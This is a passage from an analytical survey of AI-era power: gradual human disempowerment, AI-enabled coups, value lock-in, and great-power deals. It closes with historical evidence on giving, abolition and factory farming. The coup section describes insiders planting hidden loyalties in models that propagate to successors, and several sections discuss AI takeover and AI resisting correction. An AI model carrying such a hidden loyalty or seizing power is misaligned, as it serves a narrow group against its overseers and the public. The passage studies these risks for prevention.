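The size of the loss is very uncertain. One reader of the talk thought it about 80% likely that defence in space is easier than attack, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people are about space warfare. He admitted that the argument is "a little cheat-sy", since it depends on choosing the most awkward rival out of all possible values, and real competition may never produce that rival.

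A future that locusts won might not be completely worthless. Locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships, and any mind that can model itself may be conscious. Carlsmith is less hopeful that they would feel pleasure or be kind to the weak. On balance, Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require competition to be restrained a good deal, but also finds the power needed to do this frightening.

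Someone in the audience suggested that competition can also reward goodness, as when companies compete to please their customers. Carlsmith answered that markets serve people's preferences in proportion to how much money they have. Most people now get their money by working.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they have always depended on people. Once AI can do everything people do, that dependence ends, and people could lose control of all three without anyone intending it.

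A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas benefit from supplying it, and because the customer earns money by working. If machines do all the work, most people lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces. Companies that have people check every decision would lose business to those that don't. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes this process, in which managers hand over authority to AI because refusing would put them at an immediate disadvantage.

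Wages might give little warning before they collapse. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI takes over every task within a fixed time. In the model, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks.

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them, and the same could be true of governments funded by taxes on AI companies. Forethought makes a similar point about liberal values, which may have spread because societies that held them did better economically. That advantage could disappear when human labour has no economic value.

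*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison with oil states to argue for taxing AI before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens, but it wrongly describes most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Most citizens there are reasonably well off and have little say in government, so the comparison supports worries about political powerlessness more than worries about poverty.

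Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders. Intent alignment weakens this check, because a security chief hunting a banned newspaper's contacts would no longer need officers willing to make the arrests.

Culture has also depended on people's survival, so beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out too. If AI systems write, spread and respond to ideas, an idea could thrive while harming every human who came across it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote so much about Sydney that the character entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could easily take on the same persona.

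Trying to fix one of these problems can make another worse. A state could replace people's lost wages with regular payments, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. It could protect people from harmful AI-made culture, but that would give it more power over what they see and think.

In the milder outcome, people stay rich and comfortable but no longer decide where society is going. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford basic necessities.

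### If every AI does what its operator wants

Kulveit and colleagues think all this could happen even if each AI successfully pursues the goals it is given. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the baseline scenario even if AIs are aligned to their users and developers, and he doubts that humans would survive it for long.

Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind Forethought's model of moral public goods, disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that people who lose their wages can still own things. If AIs own nothing, all the income from AI work goes to the AIs' human owners, and humans as a group are as rich as ever. Even if AIs did earn wages, rapid copying could push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, or governments could tax the wages. As long as people have the money, they also decide which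 films, news and companions AI makes for them.

This doesn't help someone who has only their labour to sell. Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence, leaving wealth and power with a small number of owners, executives and officials. But Davidson doubts that those few would lose control too, because they would have truthful advisers to warn them and would be few enough to make a deal. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AIs competed, then collect the proceeds. Davidson guesses that a world in which alignment succeeds and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

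So even if AIs are intent-aligned, the arguments that people would lose wages and that states would need their citizens less still hold. The argument that nobody would stay in charge is much weaker, because it requires either competition so fierce that even the most powerful people can't stop it, or owners who don't understand what their AIs are doing.

Defenders of the original argument think this is more likely than it sounds. Shareholders already know little about what their companies do. A chief executive who sees that a practice is harmful can end it in one company, but the harm will continue if every competitor keeps doing it. Owning shares may not be enough protection, since it is hard to own part of everything in an economy that is changing very fast. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that even an AI perfectly aligned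 with its user wouldn't stop ordinary competition from becoming a race to the bottom.

People may also lose influence well before AI can replace them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, a growing share of important work could drift away from those values while humans still do part of it.

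Against this, *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that humans will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect voting to continue, but think it will matter less if politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

Recent attempts to formalise the argument haven't settled this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets it out as a flowchart in which capable AI leads to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who can't afford to live. Davidson objects to the last step because income from property or the state could replace wages. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) uses economic models in which AI acts as both worker and capital. The shift in economic control is less extreme in the versions where humans and AI work together, so the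 outcome depends partly on how long people remain useful as partners. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that progress in AI will continue without interruption.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence from 0 to 1 and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By this definition, a comfortable population that has stopped paying attention to politics isn't permanently disempowered if it could still take back control. But the score doesn't measure how influence is divided among people, which is what Davidson disagrees with Kulveit's group about, so a world with a dozen all-powerful owners and a world with billions of active citizens might both get a high score.

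Davidson also tried to construct the most convincing version of the story. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs. Their AIs don't seek power but are slightly misaligned. People find that they get ahead by giving these AIs more freedom, and they gradually adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They come to prefer advisers that play down the long-term risks, and treat anyone who uses a more truthful AI as a snob. Sensible investors keep their share for a while, but they are a shrinking minority.

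Most of this story could also happen with intent-aligned AI, because an operator who wants reassurance would get it. Davidson thinks a process this slow would at least give people time to notice and respond, with AI's help. One reply was that decades of clear scientific warnings about climate change have not led to enough action.

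## Institutional analysis: who would control the AI and how long their choices would last

Davidson thinks a quick, deliberate takeover by a few people is more likely than a slow loss of control by everyone. Obedient AI would help such a group by replacing the many accomplices a coup needs today. Someone has to drive the tanks, guard the ministries and keep the power stations running, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

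The more accomplices a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or expose it. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or warning somebody. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%. In reality, people are more likely to refuse when others do and to obey when they are afraid, but needing fewer people still lowers the plotters' risk.

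Officials and workers can also resist in milder ways. A tax inspector can deliberately lose a file, and engineers can strike or talk to a journalist, so a ruler has to keep them reasonably content. An intent-aligned AI doing the inspector's job for the ruler would not obstruct the work in this way.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways someone could get this kind of help. A president or chief executive could commission AI that is openly loyal to them personally, and give it the jobs that soldiers and officials do now. An insider at an AI company could instead give a model a hidden loyalty. If that model helped build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and an army might deploy them without knowing about it. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself. The group would then have the equivalent of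 a huge staff of highly skilled planners, hackers and weapons designers, while its opponents had nothing similar.

The safeguards target these routes. Developers and governments can adopt rules that forbid AI from helping with a coup, whoever orders it. Outside auditors can search models for hidden loyalties, and tight security can make it harder for insiders to plant them. Legislatures, courts and other companies can have the same AI capabilities as the president, so that nobody has a monopoly. These safeguards need to be in place early, because the people they restrain may later be powerful enough to remove them.

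The rule against coups is an exception to intent alignment, because a general's AI that refuses to surround parliament isn't trying to do what the general wants. If we treat the state as the AI's operator instead, someone has to decide what the state wants when the general and parliament disagree.

### Whether democracies should want obedient AI

A more radical conclusion is that liberal democracies should not aim for intent-aligned AI at all. The danger from misaligned AI is greatest during the transition and mostly disappears once people know how to build AI that does what they want, but the danger from obedient AI lasts as long as the AI does. A good operator may turn bad or hand control to a bad one. If the chance of a catastrophic abuse is 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one is 39% over a century and 92% over five centuries. Better institutions might reduce the yearly risk, but obedient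 AI also makes institutions easier to overthrow.

A democracy could allow only elected leaders to use the most powerful AI, and only under strict rules. But if a leader broke them, the AI would still obey the leader, and other people might be too weak to enforce the rules. Several countries with their own AI could restrain one another, though probably less reliably than with nuclear weapons. Everyone can tell when a country has used a nuclear weapon, but an AI attack might consist of hacking and manipulation that nobody can trace.

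The alternative is AI that serves no particular person and works more like a university or a constitutional court. Universities have their own norms, which make it harder for a donor or a minister to dictate their results. Similarly, this AI would help people and respect their rights, but resist anyone who tried to take it over. The state or private companies could own it, as they do power stations.

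Designing an AI to resist takeover makes mistakes harder to correct, because the AI might also resist people who had found a fault in it. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* points out that a small group would still control how the AI is trained. Laws could require developers to open the training to auditors and steer the AI towards valuing liberal democracy, but it is far from clear how such laws would work or who would enforce them.

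A country could also build intent-aligned AI first and convert it later. It would then have to persuade the first operators to give up more power than anyone has ever had.

### How lock-in could work

No regime has lasted forever, partly because rulers die, their heirs want different things, and officials reinterpret old instructions. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove these causes of change. MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, using the example of a government that has no military rival and wants to keep one constitution indefinitely.

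The government trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It builds all police and military robots to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building robots that don't, and to consult the AI when a case is unclear. It stores copies of the AI in several places. As the working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

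Keeping the original intact is probably the easy part. Suppose the AI consists of a trillion digits, and each digit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted each year. Once a year, the government compares the copies and corrects each digit by majority vote. With three copies, about three errors a year would get through. With five copies, one would get through every 100,000 years, and with seven, about one every 30 billion years. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so the voting would not protect against a saboteur who can reach most of them.

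Rulers could also preserve themselves. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler could design citizens who sincerely loved the regime and so didn't need to be watched.

Values could be locked in without a dictator. Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones are open to better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, parents and companies could end it just by giving each new generation of people and digital minds the morals of the day. People may also become able to edit their own beliefs. A religious believer could choose to be certain forever, whatever the evidence, and some communities might expect members to prove their loyalty this way.

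A regime that avoids change at home can still lose to an outside rival or be destabilised by a new invention. Lock-in is therefore most likely if one power dominates the world, or if defence is so much easier than attack that nobody can conquer anyone else. It is also more likely if there is little left to invent.

A government may not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. If their chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later period, even as the periods double in length, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk instead stays at 10% every decade, they have a 35% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 38,000 of lasting a thousand years. Permanent power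 therefore depends more on whether leaders keep becoming more secure than on how secure they are at first.

MacAskill thinks this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be. He expects most of that reduction to come from things other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### Reasons to doubt that anything would last forever

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, point out that the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* depends on a single institution with uncontested economic and military dominance, which has never existed. They think the important question is how one could arise, which is more about politics than technology. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that most of the world's powers might agree to set one up. Goldstein and Salib reply that people already have contracts, elections and laws, which bind them to varying degrees and for varying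 periods, so it isn't clear why they would prefer a bargain that binds them forever.

This argument works better against lock-in by agreement than against lock-in by force, because a country that got far ahead in AI would not need the others to agree. Even without a dominant world power, one country could lock in its own institutions and keep its share of the world.

Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, gives a different reason to doubt that lock-in would be permanent. Even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. People could still live under a bad regime until then. Hanson also objects that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power might be hard to dissolve afterwards.

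An AI that never changes may also have to decide cases its designers never imagined. If Madison could be consulted today, he could explain what he meant by "the people", but he had no view on whether a million copies of one mind count as one person or a million. The AI would have to extend the constitution to cover them, and small differences in how it did so could lead to very different societies under the same text.

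### A human dictator or an AI

Intent alignment reduces the risk that AI will seize power for itself, but the AI could still seize power for its operator. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson suggests that a takeover by the operator could be worse, because people fall far short of their own moral standards and are often rewarded for behaving badly. The AI models of early 2025 were nicer, more patient, more honest and less selfish than most people. Davidson acknowledges that future models may be less nice, because developers will train them more on economically useful work and less on being helpful, honest and harmless.

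But neither an AI dictator nor a human one would be typical of its kind. An AI that seized power would be one whose training had gone wrong, and a person who did so would be more likely than most people to be a narcissist or a psychopath. MacAskill worries that such a person might torture their enemies for fun.

This selection could reverse the comparison. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* points out that people know much less about what AI will value than about what humans value. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that, when values are scored out of 100, the average human scores 50 and the average AI 60. The standard deviation is 10 for humans but 30 for AI, because AI could turn out to be wonderful or completely alien. If takeovers come from humans and AIs two standard deviations below average, the human dictator scores 30 and the AI scores 0. If the standard deviation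 for AI were 15 instead, both would score 30.

A LessWrong commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that people on the site had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The commenter added that others were reading the title's "might be" as "will be".

An attempted human coup may also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that someone attempting a coup with AI would have to trust it with great power, and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI had goals of its own, it could then seize power for itself. Preventing human coups would therefore also remove one route to AI takeover.

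### A Chinese-led future or an American-led one

A country could also get far enough ahead in AI to decide most of what happens next. People in the West often assume that a future led by the Chinese Communist Party would be much worse than one led by the United States. The obvious reasons for thinking so may not be the most important ones on a roughly utilitarian view.

The Chinese Communist Party persecutes minorities and punishes dissent, but a government that nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police speech. Central planning has a poor record, but superintelligent planners could at least avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. Ordinary people might therefore live quite well. The greater loss could be in moral progress. If the best futures depend on ideas that nobody has yet accepted, an open society seems more likely to find them and take them seriously. Support for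 animals and future generations is already more common in the West, and this could matter a great deal for digital minds. The concern here is with the political system rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is a liberal democracy.

The United States has been ahead in the AI race, so any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, and neither side would feel able to slow down for safety. A large American lead would leave more room for caution, if the leaders chose to use it.

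One objection is that this comparison treats the party as fixed, when its outlook has changed enormously several times in the past century. The comparison may also be too generous to the United States. The owners of a few AI companies could end up with nearly everything, while a nominally communist party might share the gains more widely. Western democracy might not survive the arrival of superintelligence, and groups within it could leave to build harsh societies in space. The hopeful view of the party is also open to doubt, since authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control just because they felt safe. Much depends on whether AI weakens elections and courts in the winning country before they can influence what the winner does.

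### The long reflection

If nobody knows who should be in charge, one response is to put off permanent decisions. Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and discusses what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill has written that it could be worth spending many centuries on this.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that a free society could carry out such a reflection. If the economy grows by 3% a year, it will be more than 360 times larger after 200 years, and that growth will have changed society beyond recognition. A reflection that had to finish before such changes would have to stop even modest growth, and might require bans on developing AI and settling space. If reflection just means open debate, liberal societies have been doing it for centuries, and it is unclear what the proposal adds.

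This objection is strongest against a general freeze. MacAskill's examples of irreversible actions are locking in values and spreading to other stars, and a ban on those would allow most economic growth. But every country and company would have to obey it. Whoever enforced it would need a great deal of power, and might decide that the reflection should never end.

People could instead ask a superintelligence to do the reflecting, which could do millions of years' worth of thinking in an hour. If its conclusions were very different from what people believe, people would have to either give the AI the power to impose its conclusions, which would be illiberal, or let it argue its case like anyone else. Goldstein and Salib suspect that it might then persuade hardly anyone.

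### Viatopia

The long reflection is one example of what MacAskill calls "viatopia" in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). Viatopia is an intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. MacAskill compares a society seeking viatopia to a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that an education will help. He contrasts this approach with designing a perfect society, which has a terrible record, and with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. The latter is more promising, but it doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser.

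On MacAskill's provisional list, a viatopia would have things that are useful for nearly any aim, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and make trades. It would also encourage people to reflect and help better arguments win. Society should keep a wide range of futures open, and the structures that do this should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. These two goals are in tension, because the structures need stability to protect anything, but if they are too hard to overturn, they are themselves a form of lock-in.

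MacAskill formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Goldstein and Salib object to the threshold with an example. A small group with good morals could try to seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the best feasible future. A liberal society would be certain to create one worth 45%. The coup has an expected value of only 10%, but it is the only option that could produce a viatopia.

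The example is an objection to maximising the chance of reaching viatopia, which MacAskill doesn't say we should do. But people who take the goal literally could still pass over a reliable society that falls just short of the threshold, or convince themselves that their own rule would reach it.

### Early deals between great powers

Rivals might agree to share the future before they know which of them will win it. Suppose two countries each have a 50% chance of ending up with everything, and each values a share s of the future at √s. Both would agree to an equal split, because a guaranteed half is worth 0.71 to each of them and the gamble is worth only 0.5.

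Waiting makes an equal split harder to agree on. If one country's chance of winning rises to 80%, its gamble is worth 0.8, so it would want at least 64% of the future rather than half. The weaker country might accept the rest because its own gamble is worth only 0.2. If both countries have linear preferences, half the future is worth as much to them as a 50% chance of all of it, and their only reason to make a deal is to avoid a race or a war.

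A promise from a country that is about to become all-powerful is unreliable unless someone can enforce it. In Forethought's version, both countries build all their police and military AI to uphold the treaty, and let each other verify this. For this to work, researchers would need to be able to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, and neither country could have a secret AI army. The AI would also have to put the treaty above its own government's orders, so it would not be fully intent-aligned with either government.

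A treaty that works too well could also let two governments divide the future between themselves and leave out everyone else, including digital minds and people not yet born. They could share more widely, as in the scenario *AI 2040*, which gives people property rights over galaxies, but nothing would oblige them to. MacAskill lists making commitments explicitly temporary as one way to keep options open. An expiry date lets people correct a bad deal, though it also gives each side a reason to spend the intervening years preparing to do better next time.

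### Markets and democracy

Goldstein and Salib think all these proposals pay too little attention to existing institutions. They argue that markets and democracy should govern even a civilisation spread across many galaxies. Marx saw real problems in early industrial society and predicted a crisis, but liberal societies responded with welfare states and laws against monopoly, which nobody had planned. Goldstein and Salib expect something similar with AI.

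One of their arguments is that leaders who need many supporters to stay in office spend more on things that benefit everybody. A leader with $1 billion to spend who needs only 100 supporters can give each of them $10 million. If the leader needs 50 million voters, the same money comes to $20 each, and a road or vaccine programme worth $100 to every voter will win more support. The model of moral public goods gives a related reason to spread power widely, provided that people can coordinate.

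Elections also let people remove bad governments without bloodshed. Voters don't have to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell when things are going badly. Peaceful removal matters more as rulers live longer and mistakes become easier to make permanent.

But these arguments assume that leaders still depend on other people. If obedient AI can keep a leader in office after a lost election, the leader needs support only from the few people who control it. Goldstein and Salib also describe a well-known theory in which rich elites grant the vote because the poor might otherwise revolt. AI that could crush any revolt would remove that reason. Goldstein and Salib reply that ordinary people may gain access to powerful weapons too, and that the AI agents may have goals of their own and make demands on their rulers. The second reply doesn't work if the AI is intent-aligned.

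They are also less worried than Kulveit and colleagues that states funded by AI will neglect their citizens. The theory about oil states applies when most of a government's income comes from abroad and few citizens help earn it. If citizens own the AI, a government depends on them for taxes much as it does now, and they can threaten to stop production. Even if one company owned all the AI, voters could tax the company heavily or take it over. This last argument is convincing as long as the government doesn't also rely on the company's AI to enforce the law.

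In space, Goldstein and Salib favour clear private property, even if whoever arrives first gets to keep what they find. They think trade can benefit people who each want as much of the universe as possible. One civilisation could specialise in engines and another in computing, so that both get more out of their galaxies. They also point out that Standard Oil and US Steel had enormous early advantages, and neither dominates world markets today. But a rival can invent a substitute for oil more easily than for matter and energy in general. A government can also break up a company much more easily than it can break up the holdings of an owner millions of light years away.

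Goldstein and Salib don't think good futures need many people with good values, because markets serve selfish people too. This claim depends on measuring welfare by how much people get what they want. An economy full of digital minds that want only to serve would do very well by that standard, which wouldn't reassure people who think such minds deserve more.

The institutions would also need major changes to include AI. If every AI had a vote, someone could win an election by buying enough computers to run a billion copies of a loyal voter. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely do what a particular person wants, since that person already has one. For AIs with goals of their own, the law could cap their total share of the vote, limit how fast they reproduce, or require some random variation in the politics of new ones. Many of these rules would have to be in the constitution,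 so that a temporary majority couldn't remove them. But if AIs' interests turned out to matter as much as humans' do, constitutional limits on their votes would make it harder to give them a fair say.

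## The historical record: what people did with earlier gains in power and wealth

Goldstein and Salib trust markets and democracy largely because of how those institutions have adapted to change so far. The past is also the only direct evidence of what people do when they suddenly have much more wealth or power, but the sample is small. There has been one industrial revolution, and the countries that industrialised later copied the earlier ones, so they aren't independent trials.

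These cases also differ from the AI case. Every ruler and tycoon so far has aged and has depended on people who could refuse to work or fight, and none had a superintelligent adviser. The gains were also smaller. Average incomes in the richest countries have grown perhaps twentyfold since 1800, while Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the people in charge to become millions of times richer.

### What wealth did to giving

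If people's desire for comfort is satisfied sooner than their desire to help others, billionaires should already be giving away a large share of their money. Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought roughly tested this in *Convergence and Compromise*. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, so with a 5% return after inflation, they could spend $800 billion a year without becoming poorer. They give away about $50 billion a year, about 6% of that amount.

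Newer figures give much the same answer. City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World's Billionaires List* (2026) reports that Forbes counted 3,428 billionaires in 2026 with a total of $20.1 trillion, so $50 billion would now be 5% of the return. Altrata's *Billionaire Census 2026* (2026) gives a lower total of $15.1 trillion for 2025, which would make it 6.6%. As a check that doesn't use the $50 billion estimate, Fortune (2025) reported that billionaires had given or pledged about $185 billion over a decade, or 3.25% of their wealth. That implies wealth of $5.7 trillion, so the figure probably covers only Americans. Averaged over the decade, these gifts and pledges equal 6.5% of a 5% yearly return on that wealth.

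The 400 richest Americans have together given away 4.6% of their fortunes over their lifetimes. The share fell from 5% a year earlier because their wealth grew by $1.2 trillion while they gave another $32 billion, according to a Forbes article reprinted by Graphic Online. Giving varies widely between individuals. George Soros has given away 76% of his fortune and Warren Buffett 30%, according to *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026). Elon Musk has given 0.06% and Larry Page 0.03%, according to the Forbes data in ProPakistani's *Many US Wealthiest Billionaires Are Also World’s Least Charitable to the Public* (2026).

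Public promises have had limited effect so far. Since 2010, 256 individuals, couples and families have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give at least half their wealth to charity during their lives or at death. The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) found that Laura and John Arnold were the only living American signers from 2010 who had already given away that much. Of the 22 American signers who had died, eight had kept the promise. The 32 original signers who were still billionaires had become 166% richer after inflation, or almost 7% a year, net of any donations.

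A spokesperson for the Pledge called the report misleading for excluding gifts to foundations. But the institute's total of $206 billion in gifts includes $164 billion to private foundations, and the Arnolds gave mostly to their own. A better defence is that living signers can still keep the promise in their wills. The growth figure also leaves out seven signers who are no longer billionaires, probably because they gave so much away.

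Some of the people who now control AI may behave differently. All seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to InvestmentNews' *Wealthy donors stay the course on giving*. The Giving Pledge's history is a reason to wait and see how much they give, and when.

Ordinary people haven't become steadily more generous as they got richer either. Americans gave 1.7% of their disposable income in 2025, down from 2.4% in 2000 and 2005, according to *As America Nears 250, Giving USA 2026 Highlights Changing Giving Trends* (2026). In a survey it cites, 59% of people with household incomes above $70,000 who had stopped giving agreed that people with much more money should give instead, an excuse almost anyone can use. Fortune (2026) reported that Canadians give less than half the share of their income that Americans do, although the median Canadian is about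 twice as wealthy.

Much charitable giving also goes to donors' own communities. Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) lists $152 billion for religion, compared with $33 billion for international affairs and $25 billion for the environment and animals.

Governments give even less to foreigners. In 2025, the main donor countries spent $174.3 billion on aid, or 0.26% of their national income, according to the OECD (2026). That was 23% less than in 2024 after inflation, the largest yearly fall on record. The United States accounted for three quarters of the drop, according to IISD. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) cites a projection of a further 6.9% fall in 2026. SIPRI's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026) connects the shortage of aid to rearmament, a small example of donors spending money on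 rivalry instead of on something they say they want.

Taxes within a country are the big exception. Rich countries now spend around a fifth of their national income on pensions, health care and other social programmes, while in 1900 hardly any spent even 2%. Part of this spending is insurance that people buy for themselves, and nearly all of it goes to people who can vote. Still, the spending fits the idea that people will pay through taxes for shared goods that they wouldn't pay for alone.

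All this counts against the claim that abundance makes people more altruistic, though only weakly, as Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge. Suppose a man would give away only what he had above $10 trillion. With $100 billion he would give nothing, but if he were a million times richer, he would give away 99.99%. So the behaviour of today's billionaires can't rule the claim out. But it's hard to believe that anyone wants $10 trillion for the sake of comfort. More likely, very rich people keep their money for other reasons, such as controlling a company or ranking above their rivals, and those desires may never be satisfied.

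### What ended slavery

People's values also changed as they got richer, and the abolition of slavery is the most encouraging example. For thousands of years, slavery was common and few powerful people objected to it. Then Britain, which had been one of the largest slave-trading countries, banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to end slavery in most of its empire. Within about a century, most other countries had banned slavery too. If argument persuaded people that slavery was wrong, they might reach other good conclusions with the help of AI, but abolition is much weaker evidence for this if it happened mainly because of economics or luck.

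The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery once its Caribbean sugar colonies mattered less to an industrial economy. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable and growing when Parliament banned it.

Later events fit Drescher's view better. Britain paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, and its navy chased slave ships for decades. In the United States, enslaved people were still growing cotton, the country's most valuable export, when the Civil War began. Industry does not make forced labour obsolete either, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both forced millions of people to work.

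Argument clearly played a part. Hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions against the trade, and most had nothing to gain from ending it. But enslaved people also fought back. A revolt that began in 1791 ended slavery in what is now Haiti, and another in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not go on safely.

Chance may also have mattered. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that abolition might not have happened, or might have come much later, without a small group of campaigners, many of them Quakers. Ancient Greece and Rome had wealth and moral philosophers but no movement to abolish slavery. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many countries banned slavery under British pressure, so it's misleading to treat the worldwide ban as the result of many countries thinking the question through.

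So the arguments worked, but with help from rebels and the world's strongest navy. Intent-aligned AI might make good arguments easier to find, but a worker designed never to want freedom wouldn't revolt. The compensation shows what a moral trade can look like in practice. It bought freedom for around 800,000 people, but the freed people got none of the money, which went to their owners.

### Whether values will continue to improve

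The World Values Survey, which has compared people's beliefs across countries since 1981, suggests that people tend to become less traditional and more secular as their societies industrialise. As societies then move to a knowledge-based economy, people tend to put less emphasis on "survival" values, such as physical and economic security, and more on "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and having a say in public life. Even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

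Liberal values may have spread because wealth and education make people wiser, in which case AI should continue the trend. Forethought considers three other explanations. The spread may have depended on who happened to win, and today's values could look quite different if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may suit economies that depend on educated workers, and so lose their advantage once AI does the work. Or countries may have conformed to make trade easier and war less likely. None of these three explanations gives much reason to expect further progress.

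Qatar and Kuwait are very rich, but people there hold more traditional values than people in industrial countries with similar incomes. This suggests that the kind of work people do affects their values more than how much money they have. If so, wealth from AI might change values as little as wealth from oil has. But the Gulf states also differ from industrial countries in religion and history, so this evidence is far from conclusive.

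The world's values may not be converging. Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) used the same survey and found that countries' values had grown further apart since 1981, above all on tolerance and self-expression, with rich Western countries moving away from the rest.

Judging progress by modern values is also a problem, because people brought up with those values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction. Someone with a different moral theory could see large losses. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if American women had continued to have at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people. On the total view, the missing lives could be an enormous loss, though hardly anyone thinks of smaller families as a moral disaster.

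### Factory farming

Factory farming is the clearest case of growing power leading to more harm. There were no factory farms in 1900. By 2025, people were killing more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals each year, about nine for every human. Around 200 million chickens die every day.

People wanted cheap meat, and new technology let farmers supply it, though few people wanted animals to suffer. Vitamin supplements let farmers keep chickens indoors all year, and antibiotics helped the birds survive in crowded sheds. Breeders also made chickens grow faster. At eight weeks, a typical meat chicken from 2005 weighed more than four times as much as one from a 1957 breed, and many such birds have trouble walking. Each step made sense to a farmer who had to compete on price, and shoppers rarely saw how the birds lived.

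As tolerance and self-expression rose, people became more concerned about groups of humans who could protest. In the same decades, and often in the same countries, people also treated far more animals badly.

Many people might tolerate the suffering of digital minds for the same reasons they tolerate the suffering of chickens. An operator could ask an intent-aligned AI for cheap services without knowing or caring that providing them involved billions of short, miserable lives.

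One reason for hope is that most people don't want animals' suffering itself, so they would probably accept meat produced without it if the price and taste were the same, and AI could help invent such meat. But that would be a change in technology rather than in values, and it wouldn't help if the cheapest way to supply something else involved a mind that suffers.

### The worst atrocities

People have also used power to harm others on purpose. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) lists 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst caused 181 million of the 266 million deaths. The paper concludes that ideological fanaticism was a major cause of eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in China and the mass killings under Stalin, Mao and Hitler.

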